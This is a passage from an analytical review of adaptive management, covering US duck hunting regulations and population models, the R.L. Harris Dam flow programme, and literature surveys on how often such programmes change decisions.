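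After this correction, the weights came to strongly favour weak crowding effects and, by a smaller margin, additive hunting deaths. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service made weighted predictions from the four models for 1996 to 2019. It has since replaced them with one model that estimates both effects as continuous quantities, along with the uncertainty in each. This change is sensible because the truth about hunting deaths probably lies between the two extremes.

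In 2002, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service let duck hunting seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. Analysts had predicted that this would raise the mallard harvest rate by about 2 percentage points. The Service had lowered its estimate to 0.9 points by 2007 and to 0.4 by 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The change therefore seems to have had much less effect than expected, though the Service cautions that a reliable answer would need controls and random assignment.

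Analysts also learned about their own measurements. They estimate a harvest rate by dividing the share of bands that hunters report by the probability that a hunter who finds a band reports it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group 2022 Annual Meeting Report* describes new studies that put this probability at 0.90 instead of 0.73, which lowers the estimated harvest rate by 19% for the same number of reported bands. The flyway's representatives expected this to lower estimates of how many wood ducks and teal the habitat can support, but not to change the best package for these birds.

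The largest gap in the record is that every harvest-rate estimate for mid-continent mallards under the current packages, from 1998 to 2023, comes from a liberal season. This gap is a typical result of passive learning. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledges that it bases its figures for moderate and restrictive seasons on earlier assumptions, which it rescales to match what happens in liberal seasons.

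### A population goal that disappeared

For most of the programme's history, the objective for mid-continent mallards was to maximise long-term harvest, with a markdown for any year in which the population was likely to fall below a goal. With a goal of 8.5 million birds, the total to maximise was

$$\sum_t H_t \,\min\Big(1,\ \frac{N_{t+1}}{8.5}\Big)$$

where $H_t$ is the harvest in year $t$ and $N_{t+1}$ is the predicted breeding population the next spring, in millions. The 2024 count was 6.61 million. If the prediction for the following spring were the same, each duck shot would count as 0.78 of a duck.

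The markdown does little to discourage shooting within a single year. A harvest of 1 million ducks that leaves 6.61 million scores 0.78 million, while a harvest of 0.9 million that leaves 100,000 more scores 0.71 million. The goal protected ducks mainly through its effect on later years, because a larger population raised the score of every future harvest.

The Service no longer uses this formula. In *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, a discussion on a hunters' forum, Patterson noticed that the goal was missing from the 2023 calculations and that the thresholds for each package had shifted. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* gives the objective simply as the maximum long-term harvest, which it says "inherently requires perpetuation of a viable population". The 2025 report has the same objective. If its models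 are right, the population should average 7.79 million under the new policy, about 8% below the old goal.

Part of that policy looks like this, for a year that follows a liberal season:

| Mid-continent mallards | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 5.5 million | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
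| 5.0 million | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 4.5 million | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 4.0 million | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |

The 2024 survey found 5.16 million ponds, which put the choice for 2025 well within the liberal range. Lower in the table, the policy changes quickly. In a dry year, a fall from 6 to 4.5 million mallards changes it from the longest season to a closed one. Policies that maximise total harvest often change this abruptly, as constant escapement did in the fishery simulations.

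One constraint protects the hunting season, whereas most in this field protect the animals from the harvest. In 2003, the flyway councils asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When the Service left Alaska's birds out of the mid-continent group in 2008, analysts first lowered the limit to 5.25 million to match. Simulations then showed closed seasons becoming 70% more frequent, so the analysts chose 4.75 million because it kept performance about the same as before.

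### Two percent less harvest for black ducks

For the American black duck, which the United States and Canada manage together, the objective is 98% of the maximum long-term harvest. The concession sounds trivial, but it can leave noticeably more birds. In the simplest growth model, a population of size $N$ with a natural ceiling of $K$ supports a yearly harvest of $rN(1-N/K)$. The harvest is largest when $N$ is half of $K$, and at other sizes its share of the maximum is

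$$1-\Big(\frac{N-K/2}{K/2}\Big)^2$$

Setting this to 0.98 and taking the larger solution gives $N = 0.57K$. Hunters give up 2% of the maximum harvest, and the population is 14% larger. At 95%, the Service's objective for scaup, another duck, the population is 22% larger. The real models are more complicated, but a small reduction in harvest still allows a proportionally larger increase in population wherever the harvest curve is flat near its top. Aiming below the maximum also gives some protection if analysts have overestimated $r$ or $K$. An objective of 98% for mid-continent mallards would probably bring stricter seasons sooner in a decline, with little expected loss of harvest for hunters.

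The black duck programme has a second objective, fairness between the two countries. A penalty applies to any pair of national packages that would probably give one country more than 60% of the harvest. According to the working group's 2022 report, harvest rates in Canada fell even though its rules were already liberal. The penalty then made the best US policy stricter, so American hunters were giving up ducks that Canadian hunters weren't taking. The two countries' managers therefore agreed, as a temporary measure, to apply the penalty only when the best Canadian policy is moderate or restrictive.

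The idea that competition from mallards reduces breeding had been part of the black duck model from the start, but the same group dropped it. Simulations without it led to the same decisions, so the question no longer affected the choice of hunting season. This doesn't show that mallards are harmless to black ducks.

### Few mallards and a liberal season

Spring surveys in 2026 found 5.9 million mallards, according to the website HuntingLife. Murphey (2026) reported in *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, an article for the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, that this was the lowest count since 1993 and 26% below the long-term average. Krebs (2026) reported in *Mallard Numbers Continue to Decline, According to Latest USFWS Survey* that mallards had fallen 11% in a year, and so had pintails and blue-winged teal. Even so, Murphey expected the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to recommend liberal seasons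 in all four flyways for 2027–28.

The policy table for the 2025 season shows why. With 6 million mid-continent mallards, the season is liberal however dry the prairies are. With 5.75 million, it is moderate only if there are 3.25 million ponds or fewer. The count of 5.9 million covers a slightly different area, which includes Alaska but leaves out the Great Lakes states. This made no difference in 2024, because Alaska had 0.51 million mallards, the same number as the Great Lakes states combined. The Service recalculates the table every year, so these thresholds are only a guide to 2027. They fit an assessment quoted by Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, that a moderate season was "a couple of steps away".

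Ducks Unlimited's scientists blame several years of drought for the decline and think hunting has had much less influence. Harvest rates partly support this. Adult females are shot at about 0.56 times the rate of adult males, and young females at 1.35 times that rate. A moderate season instead of a liberal one would therefore let about 1% more adult females and 3% more young females survive the hunt. Even if none of them later died of other causes, that could not have prevented an 11% fall in one year. Over five or ten years it could add up to a real difference, and a restrictive season would save several times as many birds as a moderate one.

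Some hunters are unconvinced. One participant in the forum discussion accused the Service of "modifying the model to keep liberal seasons with fewer ducks". The participant confused the model with the objective, but removing the goal did lower the number of ducks at which seasons get shorter, and it happened during a long decline. Another participant, who defended the Service's science, called the timing "bad optics". A member of New Jersey's migratory bird council mentioned the falling number of hunters and described keeping them as an overriding aim, but the formula doesn't include that aim.

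A more fundamental criticism concerns the climate. Chapman and colleagues doubt that adaptive management can cope when the rules of the system change, and the duck policy assumes that ponds and ducks will keep behaving as the models describe over an unlimited future. At the 2022 working group meeting, the Atlantic Flyway's representatives questioned this unlimited horizon and wanted to explore discounting future harvests. Discounting would give less weight to the distant years, which analysts can predict least well, but it would also favour shooting more ducks now. A presentation at the same meeting covered policies that change as the system does, which address the problem more directly.

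Updating the models every year helps, but only after a change has shown up in the data. The 2023 and 2024 counts of mid-continent mallards, 6.22 and 6.61 million, were well below the average of 7.79 million that the models predict under the current policy. The cause could be a few dry years or a lasting loss of wetlands. If the loss is lasting, the predicted average is too high and the thresholds may be wrong too. It may take several more years of counts to tell which explanation is right.

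### A three-year authorisation

In August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service changed the legal process for authorising hunting seasons. It used to publish at least four documents a year. Between 2018 and 2025, the final rule came out an average of only seven days before the first season opened, according to the Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026). A single memorandum now authorises hunting for three years. According to the Service's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), the first will run from 2026–27 to 2028–29, and the agency will still review the data and decide on harvest levels every year. It can replace a memorandum early if the annual decision requires it.

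The adaptive cycle is unchanged on paper, but a season used to expire unless the Service renewed it, whereas the current rules continue for up to three years unless the Service acts. This matters only if the yearly reviews weaken, which some people in the programme fear will happen. The working group's 2022 report lists ways to halve the monitoring budget, and representatives of the Mississippi Flyway named the loss of monitoring data as one of their greatest concerns. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association's *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap* says that the Service is withdrawing from adaptive harvest management for lack of resources. The Service's own statements contradict this, and it has continued to publish the annual reports.

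In the new rule, the Service also justifies doing fewer economic analyses by arguing that yearly changes in season length and bag limits have little effect on how many days people hunt. If that were true of a change from liberal to moderate regulations, the harvest might fall by less than the models assume. The evidence can't settle this either, because recent changes have been small.

Reconsidering the whole approach has proved harder than running it. In December 2020, the working group made reviewing duck harvest management a priority, and its members surveyed state and federal biologists and drafted a statement of the problem. The Pacific Flyway then objected that the effort was unnecessary, poorly defined and outside the group's remit. It promised comments on the draft by May 2022 but, according to the Mississippi Flyway's account, never sent them, and the work stalled. Such a review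 is the slow outer loop of adaptive management, and it needs agreement from people who may be content with the current goals.

### The Harris Dam

The R.L. Harris Dam on the Tallapoosa River is a large, privately owned hydropower dam. It generates electricity in bursts when demand is high, so the river below it alternates between surges and very low water. In the spring of 2003, stakeholders in the river held a two-day workshop to agree on objectives, and they later formed a board with its own charter. *Adaptive Management of Flows from R.L. Harris Dam (Tallapoosa River, Alabama)* (Irwin, 2019) documents the process and its results.

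The board used a *Bayesian belief network* to compare flow options. This is a diagram of linked quantities, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities feeding into it. For example, flow might affect water depth and temperature, which affect spawning, which affects angler satisfaction. The software multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value to the stakeholders, adds up the results for each flow option, and ranks the options by total.

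In 2005, the dam's operators began to release short pulses of water between the main bursts of generation. Researchers then monitored the river every year until 2016 and added the results to the network. The effect of new data depends on how confident people were at the start. Suppose the board initially expected good spawning in 70% of years and was as sure of this as if it had seen ten years of data. If only four of the next 12 years are good, the estimate falls to $(7+4)/(10+12) = 50\%$. If the board had started with only two years' worth of confidence, the estimate would fall to 39%, so two stakeholders who began with different levels of confidence could still disagree about the pulses after watching the same river for 12 years.

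For fish, the researchers studied which shallow, rocky stretches each species occupied, both above and below the dam. Studies of this kind estimate two probabilities, that a species colonises an empty site in a given year, $c$, and that it disappears from an occupied one, $e$. The share of occupied sites $\psi$ then changes as

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t(1-e) + (1-\psi_t)\,c$$

and eventually settles at $c/(c+e)$. If better flows doubled colonisation from 10% to 20% a year while 20% of occupied sites still lost the species, occupancy would rise from 33% to 50%, but only to 46% after three years. The method can therefore detect an improvement in colonisation before the fish have finished spreading.

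Irwin reports that neither the fish nor the *macroinvertebrates*, such as insect larvae and snails, responded to the new flows as well as some stakeholders had hoped. It also remained unclear which flows would provide suitable depths and temperatures for wildlife and enough days for boating. Pulses shorten the periods of very low water but don't warm the water that comes out of the reservoir, so temperature may have limited the recovery. The monitoring alone can't confirm this, because the programme didn't change the temperature separately from the flow.

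The formal decision model for the dam had three system states and four flow options. This allows only 64 policies, which a computer can check instantly, but it groups very different river conditions into the same state. Three levels each for fish, invertebrates and boating would already give 27 combinations.

The programme could not collect enough data to estimate even the small model. The model has 12 pairs of a state and a flow option, and each pair needs its own probabilities for what happens next. Twelve years of monitoring provide only 11 year-to-year changes. If the operators kept the same flow option throughout, all 11 fall into three of the 12 pairs, and the model's predictions for the other nine still come entirely from expert judgement.

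The next opportunity to change how the dam was run came from outside the programme, when the dam's owner, Alabama Power, began renewing its federal licence in 2018. Irwin suggests that adaptive management could continue under a new licence. In its 2021 application, the company proposed a continuous minimum flow, a different treatment from the pulses. The years of monitoring are still useful as a baseline, but they offer only indirect evidence about how the fish would respond to a continuous flow.

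### What the two records can support

| | Ducks | Harris Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Every year | Once, in 2005, then at licence renewal |
| Time from decision to first measured effect | About a year and a half | A year for early signs, several for fish to spread |
| Monitoring | Continental counts, bands and hunter surveys | Yearly sampling of fish and invertebrates |
| Objectives | Mainly harvest, with limits | Power, wildlife, boating and others |
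| Actions tried recently | Liberal seasons only | One changed flow regime |

The duck programme has much better data than the dam. The standard error of the 2024 mallard count was under 4%, and analysts can check the harvest separately using the bands. Its problem was also easier, because it concentrates on one objective that managers can measure. The dam's stakeholders tried to represent more of what people wanted from the river, so they had more relationships to estimate and far less data.

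Neither programme has a control group. No comparable population of mallards lived through the same droughts under shorter hunting seasons. At the dam, the upstream sites help show how weather affects fish, but they never had the surges that the pulses were meant to relieve. The programme's yearly monitoring also began the same year as the new flows. A change after 2005 could therefore come from the pulses, a run of dry or wet years, or a recovery already under way.

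Managers could learn more by deliberately varying what they do. For ducks, if the uncertainty in the Service's harvest rates reflects ordinary variation between years, it would take about ten moderate and ten liberal seasons to show that moderate seasons reduce the harvest rate. The harvest rate differs so much more between restrictive and liberal seasons that one of each could be enough, but hunters in the Mississippi Flyway would lose half of their season. Showing an effect on the number of ducks would take longer still, because ponds vary so much.

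On the Tallapoosa, researchers would learn little from switching flows every year, because fish that colonised a site in one year would still be there in the next. Each flow regime would have to last perhaps five years. Federal hydropower licences usually run for 30 to 50 years, which is long enough for at least six such periods if the licence allows the flows to change and somebody pays for the monitoring.

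## Surveys of how often these methods are carried through in practice

The US duck programme, the Harris Dam and the Delaware Bay framework are unusual because people kept detailed records of them for a decade or more. To estimate how typical such programmes are, several researchers have counted how many attempts at adaptive management resulted in a changed decision. The totals are low, though they depend heavily on what counts as an attempt.

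### Counting projects

In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, Walters (2007) applied the strictest standard, which requires managers to treat policy choices as deliberate, large-scale experiments. By then there had been more than 100 attempts, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most failed in that no experimental programme began, and the few that did begin had serious monitoring problems. The duck programme would arguably fail this standard too, because it has not varied hunting seasons as an experiment.

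Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, accepted a wider range of designs. In October 2011 they searched the Web of Science, a database of academic articles, for English-language work that mentioned adaptive management, then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles in ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation | 1,336 |
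| Articles that emphasised adaptive management | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with a conceptual model | 13 |

By their classification, fewer than half of the last 13 monitored regularly and changed practice in response. Those that did include the duck programme, the reintroduction of the hihi in New Zealand, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, the control of sika deer in Japan and a set of British farm wildlife schemes. Only three of the 13 had run for more than ten years. None was a fishery, although adaptive management began with fisheries.

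Later writers sometimes make these figures look worse than they are. Micheletti, Mello and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* that fewer than 1% of the 1,336 studies included monitoring data. That figure comes from dividing 13 projects by 1,336 articles, most of which only discussed the method, and it leaves out the other 14 projects with quantitative results. Of the 54 projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, half published quantitative results and about a tenth are known to have changed a decision because of monitoring. The latter share could be higher, because Westgate and colleagues did not classify the other 41 projects this way.

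Another review, which Micheletti and colleagues also cite, covered 187 papers published in 2009. More than half recommended adaptive management, but only 15 reported using it. On average, those 15 described fewer than five of the method's eight components, and they most often left out stakeholder participation and repetition of the cycle. Nine reported success, one reported failure and five didn't give an outcome. "Success" could mean progress towards a goal, better relations with stakeholders or informative monitoring.

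The most recent count, by Micheletti and colleagues, was also low. Of the 118 studies they examined for their work on invasive species, fewer than 3% (at most three) covered both invasive species and adaptive management and gave details of how the adaptive management was done.

Their own project did adjust its methods in response to monitoring. They set out to remove black rats from Ilha do Meio, an 18-hectare island off Brazil, and planned for 49 rats and half a kilogram of poison bait per hectare. Trapping in August 2017 put the density at 540 rats per hectare, so they used about ten times as much bait and added several hundred bait stations. Crabs were eating the bait and mould was spoiling it, so they switched to pellets in upturned bottles. By October the density was down to 3.5 rats per hectare, and in January they caught none. Two native species, a seabird and a skink, then grew significantly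 faster than on a neighbouring island.

The original plan would almost certainly have left rats on the island, so the benefit of adjusting it is fairly clear. But the team could see the effect of each change within weeks, whereas a salmon manager would need decades to complete five such cycles.

Database searches also miss some long programmes. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025), in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, describe one that began in South Africa's Kruger National Park more than 25 years ago and spread to all the country's national parks. Managers and stakeholders agree on a desired state for a park and break it into measurable targets. They also set upper and lower limits for ecological indicators, and they act or study further when an indicator crosses a limit.

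The best-known reviews don't mention this programme. Roux and colleagues found 38 relevant publications by searching two databases for its name, then added 36 more from their own knowledge and reference lists, so the name search found only about half of the literature. Because Roux and colleagues have worked in the programme, their account is better evidence that it lasted than that it helped wildlife.

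### Why projects stop

Walters traced most failures to three causes: too little money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to lead a complicated programme. In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (2023), Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the adaptive management process, 14% laws and institutions, and 13% the ecosystem. The process category includes staff shortages, poor leadership and the culture of agencies, so the 73% does not reflect only problems with the method itself. The count measures how often researchers mention an obstacle, which may differ from how much damage it does.

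Funding often runs out before results are available. *Grasping at water* (2025), a review of freshwater conservation, reports that funding for monitoring after a project remains rare, while effects on long-lived fish can take decades to appear. In *How Can We Improve If We Don't Measure?*, Freestone, Canham and colleagues (2026) tried to evaluate riverbank replanting but could not because the monitoring data were missing. Westgate and colleagues found 61 articles about projects under way or finished and 58 about projects still being set up. Some of the 58 articles were recent, but the projects in others may never have got past that stage.

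Experiments are also hard to approve. To learn quickly, managers need to compare very different treatments, such as much more frequent burning or heavier logging, and Westgate and colleagues note that laws and agency traditions may rule these out. In their recent essay *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine add that officials often want a single authoritative prediction. Their example is the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam, where non-native, predatory smallmouth bass may be establishing themselves. Officials ask how bad the invasion will be and which action will stop it. Johnson and Pine recommend that officials instead write down rival hypotheses and decide in advance how each possible result would change their actions.

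Someone also has to keep the scientists, stakeholders and officials working on the same problem. Johnson and Pine call this person a decision analyst and argue that few people have the training, because ecology courses seldom teach decision analysis or facilitation. When no one is appointed, a researcher often takes on the role informally and may steer the process towards a favoured policy. If that researcher leaves, the partnership may break up.

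Stakeholders can also leave a programme. *Engaging stakeholders for adaptive management using structured decision analysis* (Irwin et al., 2009) attributes many failures to people who never felt represented or who lost their influence once the programme had begun. But keeping everyone involved isn't enough: on the Missouri River, a formal committee gave many groups a voice, and some of them still worked outside it to limit what the recovery programme could do. Walters's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* gives the example of California's marine reserves, where the law required an adaptive approach and many stakeholders helped choose the sites, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that could show which reserves worked.

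Apparent success can also end the learning. *Capitalizing on integrated landscape approaches for wildfire risk mitigation* describes a Spanish scheme that pays shepherds to graze firebreaks according to how much vegetation their animals remove. The scheme began with an adaptive design, but seemingly good early results and institutional inertia kept the organisers from continuing to learn and adjust.

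### Optimisation and reinforcement learning

Reviews of computed policies mostly count publications, and few examine whether the policies were put into use. Giuliani, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021), in *A state-of-the-art review of optimal reservoir control for managing conflicting demands*, trace how research on dam operation changed as society's demands changed. They favour methods that test policies in a simulator, because these can represent the problem and its uncertainties more realistically. They also suggest designing policies that respond to more kinds of information. These recommendations are for researchers and give little evidence of what dam operators have adopted.

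*Model Predictive Control of water resources systems* (Castelletti, Ficchì and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 149 papers on model predictive control, a related method. A model predictive controller uses a forecast to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with a new forecast. The review found that most applications were so specific to one system that their results hardly transfer to others.

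A systematic review of 40 articles on reinforcement learning in water management found that researchers trained their agents mainly in simulators rather than on historical data. The reviewers left the step from simulation to real operation for future research.

The experiments in the earlier sections fit this pattern. Nine of them trained agents to manage a natural resource: two on the Nile (one of which also covered the Susquehanna), and one each on the upper Yangtze, a pumped-storage plant, the *Gym4ReaL* dam, the Baba dam, walleye lakes, northern forests, and sea otters with abalone. All nine tested their policies in simulation. Four (the two Nile studies, the forest study and the otter study) kept the objectives separate during training. None reported using a policy to set a real quota or open a real dam gate. The nine are a small, unsystematic selection, but most date from 2025 or 2026.

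Computed policies are used in practice. Dynamic programming produces the table used to set US duck seasons, and scientists tuned ICCAT's bluefin formula in a simulator, much as a reservoir planner tunes a release rule. People can print out the duck table and check the bluefin formula by hand, which is not possible with a neural network. Both policies also came from organisations that, unlike a research group with a better algorithm, already had the authority to set the rules and had paid for the surveys.

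An agent could in principle learn from past records, without a simulator or a field trial. Chapman and colleagues point to an agent that learned treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. The difficulty is *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how well a policy that nobody followed would have done. Hospitals treat thousands of patients in many different ways, so their records include close matches for most treatments, whereas wildlife agencies have one population and often repeat the same decision. The recent mid-continent duck records all come from liberal seasons, so no algorithm could learn the effect of a moderate season from them alone.

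### What the counts leave out

Westgate and colleagues found no paper in which the demands of monitoring had ended a project, and none of the 15 applications from 2009 listed cost or stakeholders as an obstacle. These problems may not be rare, though, because a team that has lost its funding has little to publish. Projects that fail early seldom produce an article, so the published ones are mostly those that avoided these problems.

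Publication bias can also hide successes. Agencies often describe their work in internal reports, which Westgate and colleagues think may explain why fisheries are missing from their survey. Researchers also have no special incentive to write such work up for journals. Westgate and colleagues paired each of the 61 articles with another from the same journal and found that the adaptive management articles were cited no more often than the articles they were paired with.

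The label "adaptive management" leads surveys to include some cases wrongly and miss others. Many agencies say they practise adaptive management when they only react to problems as they come up, and one 2009 paper uses the term only in its title. ICCAT calls its bluefin rule a "management procedure", so a search for "adaptive management" could easily miss it.

The most serious gap is the shortage of evidence that completing the cycle improves the resource. Conservation Measures Partnership (2021), which promotes a widely used adaptive framework, began a study of the framework's effects by acknowledging that little robust evidence supported the common assumption that such frameworks make conservation more effective. None of the 15 applications from 2009 compared adaptive management with an alternative. Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026) explains that such comparisons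 are scarce because conservationists can rarely assign protection or treatment at random, for ethical and practical reasons.

### The method or its institutions

Johnson and Pine argue that institutions are to blame. An official who admits uncertainty invites criticism now, while the benefit of learning may go to a successor. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so over time their leaders become less suited to running experiments. Roux and colleagues also note that most of the known barriers affect every kind of management. Westgate and colleagues add that no rival approach is clearly better, since trial and error looks simpler only because it hides the uncertainty.

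Chapman and colleagues put more of the blame on the method itself. They think managers often depart from a model's recommendations because the model leaves out too much of the real problem, and they doubt that the method can cope with a changing climate. Månsson and colleagues share this concern, and warn that learning one cycle at a time may be too slow when the climate and land use are changing quickly. For very rare species, there may be too few populations to compare treatments at all.

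The institutional explanation fits more of the recorded failures. Most of the attempts Walters counted ended before an experiment began, so they never tested whether the models were good enough. But the method is still partly at fault, because adaptive management needs more monitoring, analysis and political courage than a fixed rule does. An agency that can't supply these may do better with a cautious fixed quota. Settling the question would require comparing similar agencies that used different methods, and none of these reviews does so.

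The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Johnson and Pine would restrict the method to a fairly narrow set of problems. They list seven conditions, including that the decision must recur, the agency must have the legal authority to make it, stakeholders must be willing to compromise, scientists must be able to build plausible models, and managers must be free to change course later. If any condition fails, they advise using another approach. The Harris Dam would have had trouble meeting the requirement that the decision recur, since its main flow decision came up so rarely.

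They want agencies to answer these questions in writing before calling any programme adaptive. If agencies published the answers, later reviewers could start from a list of programmes at launch, including those that later failed, instead of searching for the ones that lasted long enough to produce an article.
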